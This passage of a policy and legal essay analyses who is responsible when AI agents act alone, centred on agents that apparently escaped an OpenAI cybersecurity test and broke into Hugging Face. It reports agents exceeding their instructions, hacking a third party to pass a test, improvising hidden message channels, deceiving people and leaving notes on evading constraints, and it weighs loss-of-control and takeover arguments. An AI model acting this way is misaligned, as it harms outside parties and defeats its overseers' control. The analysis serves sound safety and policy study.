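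Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without slowing machines down, so he programmed it to check each one for an existing copy. Programmers could have defeated the check by making their machines always report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. It reinfected machines far faster than he had expected, and many crashed. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

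A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove that he meant to cause the damage. The law then punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more, so the dispute was about whether "intentionally" applied only to the access or also to the loss.

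The court held that the law's mental requirement applied only to the access. The 1984 version had applied it to both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress kept it only for the access. The court also rejected Morris's claim that he had only exceeded the access he already had through his university accounts. He had used a flaw in the mail program to get into other computers, not to send mail, and the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

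This reasoning fits well when a person orders an AI agent to attack. Morris did not pick individual victims or approve any step after he released the worm, but he was still guilty because he had designed it to enter other people's computers. The same reasoning would apply to the people who ran exploit_agent, if the police could find them.

It fits OpenAI much less well. Morris meant to break into computers and was surprised by the damage, whereas OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to break into any outside computer. A closer comparison would be a student who tested a worm on a laboratory network that he wrongly believed was closed. Congress chose the word "intentionally" partly to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and the student's worm would probably have escaped through carelessness.

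The student would look worse if he had seen the worm get out once and then restarted the experiment. OpenAI restarted its own experiment after such an escape on 7 July, although it believed it had fixed the problem. The restart is evidence of carelessness, and perhaps recklessness, but not of a wish to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Britain's hacking law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the law dates from 1990 and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence.

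### Lawsuits and investigations

The known proceedings over the Hugging Face attack are civil lawsuits and official inquiries, not criminal charges. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to the company, saying it might have violated consumer and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

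On 29 September, a legal nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California law. The complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing someone or something to access them, without permission. It also relies on a state law, in effect since January 2026, that bars a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

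That law removes one excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly and that LASST itself was injured. It says the injury was the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but LASST's founder said the group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting.

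California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under a different theory. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its testing. The alleged knowledge is about how OpenAI ran its tests, not about the attack, so the state does not have to show that anyone wanted Hugging Face attacked. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

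California wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the practices and impose fines of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. Eighty violations would mean a fine of $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but if a court counted a million misled users separately, the fine would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests models might matter more to the company than a small fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

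Courts can decide who is responsible more easily when a company intends its agent to access the sites it does. In March 2026, a federal court used the CFAA to stop the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon, as the lawyer Zefang Wu recounts. Perplexity had built the agent to help people on sites like Amazon's, so there was no question of whether the agent had acted on its own.

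### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described this problem long before AI agents could carry out attacks. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns changes its behaviour in ways its makers cannot fully predict, so at some point they have too little control to be blamed fairly. The machine cannot take the blame either, so nobody can fairly be held responsible.

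In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed separating accountability from moral responsibility. They argued that an artificial agent can be the source of a harmful act, and that people can monitor, modify or shut down the agent without assuming it has a mind that deserves blame. Lemieux and Abouzeid adopt this position in their work on deviant agents. It fairly well describes what happened to OpenAI's research model, which the company stopped using on 25 July. But shutting down a model does not compensate a victim, and it penalises the developer only by depriving it of the model.

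In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that Matthias had treated several problems as one. The 2026 cases support their argument, because the gaps differ greatly in size.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | In the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | deserving blame or punishment | nobody intended the Hugging Face attack, though some staff may have been careless or reckless |
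| Moral accountability | being able to explain one's own conduct and the system's | OpenAI could explain why it resumed testing, but the agents' motives took outsiders days of study |
| Public accountability | officials explaining decisions to citizens | AISI published a 35-page report on its own incident |
| Active responsibility | a duty to prevent future harm | falls on developers, testers and companies that host the tools or targets |

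OpenAI is a private company, so it is accountable to the public mainly through regulators. California complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude from this literature that only active responsibility can be allocated in advance by design. They assign duties of prevention to developers, their testing partners, operators and platforms, and keep these duties separate from blame. This separation is sensible for prevention, since a software registry can remove malicious packages even if it did nothing wrong. But it does not settle who should pay when prevention fails, and a long list of responsible parties can make it easier for each to blame the others.

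### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

A common reply to Matthias is that people remain responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, even if they could not predict the machine's exact actions. For example, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite even without knowing whom the dog would bite. The California complaint applies this reasoning to OpenAI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

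There is strong evidence that, after the warnings of May and June, OpenAI's staff could have seen that a second escape was possible without understanding the agents' reasoning, and that they could have delayed the test.

An attack on another company was only slightly harder to foresee. The agents' task was to exploit software, so an agent that got out would probably exploit any software that stood in its way. The cooperation among hundreds of agents surprised even a specialist like Cotra. But in negligence cases, courts usually require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact scale or course, so failing to foresee the cooperation would probably not excuse OpenAI.

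The complaint also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. These are weaker evidence, because such warnings were long about people using AI to carry out attacks. A company can expect criminals to misuse its model without expecting the model to attack anyone unasked. The records from May and June are much more persuasive because they concern OpenAI's own agents.

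*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that people should expect such incidents as technology grows more complicated, and even welcome them as preparation for malicious attacks. If such incidents are to be expected, the next developer will find it harder to claim that one came as a surprise. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because the record can help them defend against a charge of recklessness. It could also hurt a company that wrote down a warning and carried on.

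In the Hugging Face case, Matthias's gap is mostly in criminal culpability. OpenAI could not control each agent, but it controlled the network, the filters and the decision to run the test. The gap would be wider if someone downloaded an open model, asked it an ordinary question about health spending and found that it had broken into a government website. The user might have had no reason to expect the break-in, and the developer could not monitor or stop the agent.

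### Rules written with a person in mind

Some recent rules are still written as if the attacker were human. An American executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the legal risk for companies that test agents, but its wording most naturally describes someone who chose to attack.

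California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law lists three ways a model could create such a risk. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It could also evade the control of its developer or user.

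Only the weapons category depends on a person receiving help. The category for unsupervised acts makes much the same substitution as Ohm but doesn't require proof that anyone intended the result, so it can cover both exploit_agent and the agents at Hugging Face. SB 53 also requires developers to assess risks from models they use only internally, which matters because OpenAI never meant to release the research model.

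A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion caused far less harm than that. The heading of California's complaint cites the state's nuisance and unfair-competition laws, not SB 53.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them easier for malicious actors to carry out. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

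The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit neatly under either heading. No malicious actor received help, and OpenAI could still shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. A developer could measure help to criminals under one heading and resistance to shutdown under the other, and still miss an agent that hacks a third party to pass a test. But the Code's wording is broad enough to cover such an agent if a developer looks for one, since OpenAI clearly failed to direct its agents reliably.

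Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act has a deeper problem, because it tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that humans in well-defined roles share responsibility for it. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly. The Act also applies to providers that put systems or models on the EU market, so it is uncertain whether it covers an unreleased research model.

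### Company thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. The versions that three leading developers published in 2025 differed considerably in how they treated hacking. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 described its cyber threshold as uplift, meaning enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Read literally, this threshold would not cover an agent that attacks without orders, because the agent gives nobody such help.

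OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came closer to describing an agent. A model reached the "high" level if it removed bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets. One way to reach "critical" was to be able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Both levels concerned what the model could do, though somebody still supplied the goal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had no formal cyber threshold and listed hacking among the abilities that needed more study.

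Wording about autonomy alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because most of the required safeguards applied to a model's release. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before deployment at the high capability level, and during development only at the critical level. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for its thresholds on AI research, not those on hacking.

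A developer can learn whether a model has crossed the threshold only by running a dangerous test, so rules for internal testing have to assume that it has until the results are in. According to Boone, OpenAI has since July created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The framework addresses conduct as well as ability.

### When a state runs the agent

Intention matters less in international law when a state's own officials exceed their orders. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a government body's official acts count as acts of the state even if the body disobeyed instructions. An AI agent is not an official, but the simplest approach is to treat it as equipment that the body operates.

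AISI is part of the British government, so if one of the people its agents tried to deceive lived abroad, Britain could hardly excuse itself by saying that nobody had ordered the deception. Britain might still not have broken any international obligation, because the known harm was slight and states disagree about when an intrusion violates sovereignty.

A state generally answers for a private group's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled the group, so a spy agency that hires hackers could try to blame the hackers' AI agent for going too far. OpenAI is a private company, so its agents' attack was not automatically an act of the United States. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. In such a crisis, a government might have to respond before it knew whether anyone had ordered the attack.

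## Whether an autonomous attacker needs general competence

People have usually treated cyber offence and loss of control separately, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Agents that attack by themselves may connect the two, because they seem to need abilities that are useful for much more than hacking.

General agentic competence is the ability to plan over many steps, recover from failure, use unfamiliar tools and coordinate, in any field. The argument runs as follows:

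1. An AI system that helps a human attacker needs only useful knowledge of one field, because the person supplies the planning and judgement.
2. An AI agent that attacks alone has to supply the planning and judgement itself.
3. Planning and judgement are useful in any field, so an agent that has them for hacking has general agentic competence.
4. Loss-of-control arguments assume AI agents with general agentic competence.
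5. A misuse argument about autonomous attackers therefore relies on the same competence as a loss-of-control argument.

### Helpers, worms and agents

The safest premise is that a tool can help a human attacker without being generally competent. Security researchers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to software and watch for crashes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University called such tools "superhuman" at finding flaws. But a fuzzer cannot decide which company to attack or what to do with a crash. The chatbots in the uplift trials knew about many subjects, but the argument about biological weapons depended only on their knowledge of biology.

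The premise that an agent attacking alone needs general competence is too broad. The Morris worm broke into computers without any judgement because Morris had worked out its methods beforehand and written them into the code. An agent needs to plan for itself only when nobody has worked out the steps of the attack in advance.

Many systems fall between a worm and an independent agent. In Incalmo and the framework behind the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, human-written software did part of the planning. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the real unit of cyber risk is the whole system, including the model's tools and the software around it. That is the right unit for a defender, who has to stop the attack wherever the plan came from. The argument about general competence, however, depends on which part does the planning, because a model that makes its own plans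 may be able to plan other things, while a plan written into attack software is useful only for attacks.

Models have needed less of this help over time. In January, Schneier (2026) quoted an Anthropic post saying that Claude models could now attack networks of dozens of machines with standard open-source tools, whereas earlier models had needed custom ones. In April, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview little more than a one-paragraph request to find a weakness in a program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The researchers still supplied some of the plan. They had one agent rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, assigned a separate agent to each file,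 and had another agent check the results.

### Where the hacking skill came from

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

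This is good evidence that a company can produce an AI skilled at hacking without intending to, but weaker evidence that the skill is general. A model "not explicitly trained" to hack may still have had a lot of relevant practice, since models learn from public writing about security, and finding out why a program crashes is ordinary programming work. Some of the improvement may therefore be general only within software.

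The statement also doesn't support the claim that hacking skill requires general competence, which the argument depends on. It suggests only that general competence is enough to produce hacking skill. Similarly, a good mathematician can usually do arithmetic, but a calculator can do arithmetic without being good at mathematics.

The Hugging Face intrusion gives more direct evidence about which abilities an attack uses. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the intrusion was "trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities". The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so size probably does not explain why it did more of the attack. But OpenAI may have run many more agents on it, so each model's share of the attack is weak evidence of which was more inclined to attack.

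The agents began leaving one another messages during work unrelated to hacking. OpenAI thinks they learned to improvise such channels by generalising from their training with its official collaboration tool. If so, training intended to help agents work together better also helped them organise an attack.

The agents' coordination looked much like ordinary project management, and its methods were not specific to breaking into computers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had developed rules for who owned a task and when others could veto, pause or stop it. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator, sometimes through other agents.

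This supports the claim that general abilities help an attacker, but it does not prove that an attacker needs them. The "other capabilities" in OpenAI's description could include hacking. Researchers could run a cleaner test by giving two copies of a model the same hacking training, training only one of them to persist and cooperate on office work, and comparing the two on a cyber range. They could also test the reverse by training a model almost entirely on hacking and seeing whether it improved at office work.

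### The case for a narrow attacker

Hacking may be unusually easy to automate, and if so, an AI's success at it would be little evidence of ability in other fields. One reason hacking may be easier is that a computer can often check the result immediately. When Carlini and colleagues looked for flaws in how programs handle memory, a standard tool confirmed each crash, and they had not yet seen a false alarm on the video software FFmpeg.

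Failed attempts also cost little. The researchers ran their system about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000, or under $20 a run, and one run found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. An attacker can also work this way on a private copy of a program, where failed attempts alert nobody.

Cheap attempts can take the place of good judgement only if the check is reliable. If a share *p* of attempts produces a real result, and the check wrongly accepts a share *f* of the rest, then

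*share of accepted results that are real = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)*

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A perfect check accepts only those ten, but a check that wrongly accepts 5% of the failures adds about 50 false results. Only about 17% of the accepted results are then real, and someone has to sort them. That may be why invented findings were such a problem in the 2025 espionage campaign, where nothing could automatically confirm that a stolen document was important.

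An attacker therefore needs broader competence for some parts of an attack than for others. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Part of an attack | How the agent can check its work | Cost of a failed attempt | General competence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a copy of a program | the program crashes | a little computing | little |
| Writing an exploit | it runs on the copy | a little computing | some |
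| Spreading through an unfamiliar network | a login or command works | may alert defenders | a good deal |
| Choosing which data to steal | often no automatic check | wasted time, greater risk of discovery | a good deal |
| Deceiving or extorting people | their replies, perhaps days later | suspicion | most |

Models are also better at some kinds of hacking than others. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* describes Mythos as strongest on widely used open-source software and weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems. It cites David Lie and Bruce Schneier's argument that someone with the missing expertise could still use the model successfully against such systems. In that case, a person again supplies part of the skill, so the attacker is not fully autonomous.

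*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models below the top tier. This could mean that hacking takes less general ability than people thought, or that cheap models now have a good deal of it. Their hacking scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but their scores on long tasks in other fields would help.

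It seems quite possible for a system to be expert at finding flaws and writing exploits but good at little else. exploit_agent already had a fairly fixed routine of comparing updates, writing an attack and launching it. A narrow system combined with such a routine could do great damage by attacking thousands of computers that share a flaw. It is much harder to imagine a narrow system entering an unfamiliar organisation, figuring out how its staff and computers work together, and deciding what is worth taking, because much of that task is understanding an ordinary business.

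No clear example of a narrow autonomous attacker has appeared. Where investigators identified the models behind the attacks of 2025 and 2026, the models were general-purpose. That may change, since OpenAI expects attackers to "refine and distill" groups of attacking agents. Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model could keep the hacking skill but lose many of the larger one's other abilities. A narrow attacker made this way would still have been derived from a more general one.

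### The sceptics and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor are well-known critics of the idea that AI is heading towards a sudden takeover. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects its portrayal as a "highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". They do not mean that AI will be harmless, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

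They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. In their May 2026 essay, they accepted that this delay does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new ability without reorganising a company around it. They argued that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and that defenders had eventually benefited from earlier tools such as fuzzers. The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for an agent that also breaks in and spreads, because a person using a fuzzer still has to carry out those steps.

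In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after the Hugging Face attack, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in effect reply to the numbered argument. They write that cyber offence has "unique properties that allow agents to carry it out autonomously". If so, an agent may succeed at hacking without succeeding in other fields. They therefore reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would build defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

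Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted two mistakes. They had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are. This unevenness is a good explanation of why hacking advanced faster than some other work, and their own research fits it. An August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance* argues, on early evidence from two case studies, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

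But unevenness also makes their approach harder to carry out. If rapid progress in hacking surprised people who study AI, rapid progress in another field could surprise them too. Defending against one specific danger at a time works only if somebody identifies the next one early enough. The writer Derek Thompson had raised a similar objection before the attack, arguing that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know which risks will emerge. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports him, since the model was much better at hacking than its predecessor even though the company had not explicitly trained it for that.

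*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies more broadly that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how much superintelligent AI would change. It suggests their essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true. That explanation may be correct, but it is not evidence about what agents can do.

Other sceptics object to calling the agents autonomous at all. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, attributes the attack to neglected engineering. She argues that crediting models with "autonomy or intent" they lack helps OpenAI escape responsibility and makes its products look powerful. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agrees that the agents did "unexpectedly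 bad things" but objects to a popular summary calling them secret AI "civilizations".

These warnings about language and blame are useful, but the numbered argument depends on whether the agents found a route that nobody gave them, not on whether they had intentions or a civilisation. The records show that they did find one. Better engineering would have contained the agents without making them less capable. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's kind of testing was "totally normal" and had gone on for years. In his view, models had now become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

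### Evidence for one risk as evidence for the other

People can lose control of a program that has no general competence, as happened with the Morris worm, which spread far beyond what its maker intended. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes a related criticism, that writers on rogue AI expect the danger to come from a future superintelligence and neglect what existing AI could do in cyberspace. General competence matters mainly for the larger claim that AI agents could escape human control for good, because to do so they would have to obtain resources, avoid discovery and respond to whatever people tried next.

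If that larger claim and the fear of autonomous attackers both depend on general competence, evidence for one is evidence for the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that agents have general competence. The forecaster puts the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe at 10% if they have it and zero if they do not, or 5% overall. Investigators then report that agents have carried out whole intrusions alone. The forecaster thinks such a report would have an 80% chance of appearing if agents had general competence, and a chance *n* if they did not, since narrow attackers might do the same. With a starting chance *g* of general competence,

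*new chance of general competence = 0.8g ÷ (0.8g + (1 − g)n)*

If narrow attackers are unlikely, with *n* at 20%, the report raises the chance of general competence from 50% to 80% and the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe from 5% to 8%. If *n* is 60%, the chances rise to only 57% and 5.7%, and if *n* is 80%, they stay at 50% and 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the dispute about narrow attackers matters, since the easier it is to build one, the less can be learned about loss of control from an autonomous attack.

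If agents kept failing at long projects outside hacking, a forecaster should worry less about loss of control and somewhat less about autonomous attackers, though attackers skilled only at hacking would remain possible.

The shared premise also makes it more likely that both kinds of harm occur. Suppose the chance of severe misuse by autonomous attackers is 20% with general competence and zero without it. If general competence has a 50% chance, severe misuse has a 10% chance overall. If it were independent of loss of control, the chance of both would be 10% × the original 5%, or 0.5%. But if both depend on general competence and are otherwise unrelated, loss of control has a 10% chance given general competence, and the chance of both is 50% × 20% × 10%, or 1%.

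Some people fear autonomous attackers but dismiss loss of control because they think agents are too incompetent. This common combination of views needs more defence than it usually gets, since its holders have to explain how the attackers manage without general competence. They could reply that hacking is a special case, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, or that competent agents will have harmless goals or remain under control.

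### What competence leaves open

An agent that is able to carry out attacks may not be inclined to. GPT-6 Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's later tests only GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the systems around the test. The instructions and software in OpenAI's products also made such attacks much rarer without any change to the model's training.

A loss-of-control argument therefore also has to assume that agents pursue aims nobody authorised and keep pursuing them when people object, that people then fail to stop them, and that the harm is severe and hard to reverse. The forecaster's 10% might come from multiplying a 50% chance of lasting unauthorised aims, a 50% chance that people fail to stop the agents, and a 40% chance that catastrophe results.

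The incidents of 2026 support the first part of this best. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that arguments about loss of control that were "once theoretical are now being borne out by reality". That is fair for unauthorised behaviour, but there is much less evidence that the aims last, since the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to pass their test. Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack. An agent may also leave notes only to finish a task.

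The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists behaviour that would be stronger evidence, such as copying weights to outside servers, deleting successor models and getting around attempts at shutdown. Its scale has five levels, starting at Level 0, where nobody has observed such signs. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts recent incidents at Level 2, citing deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, among other behaviour.

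Whether people can stop an agent depends on them as well as on the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) borrows a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure and looks for where control breaks down. A more capable agent can find gaps in that control that a weaker one would miss, so the forecaster's 50% would have to change as models improved.

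Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good spent on controlling agents than on giving them the right goals. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if it gets the right investment, and note that agents misbehaved conspicuously while they were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but do not expect them to be enough for more capable agents.

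A misuse argument does not need most of these premises. A criminal who runs an agent supplies the harmful goal, wants the attack to continue and has good reason to remove the controls. An attack like the one on Hugging Face requires an agent that exceeds its instructions and a developer that fails to stop it in time, but the agent needs no lasting aims of its own. If agents become competent enough for all three outcomes, attacks ordered by a person should therefore be the easiest to bring about, followed by attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and then a permanent loss of control.
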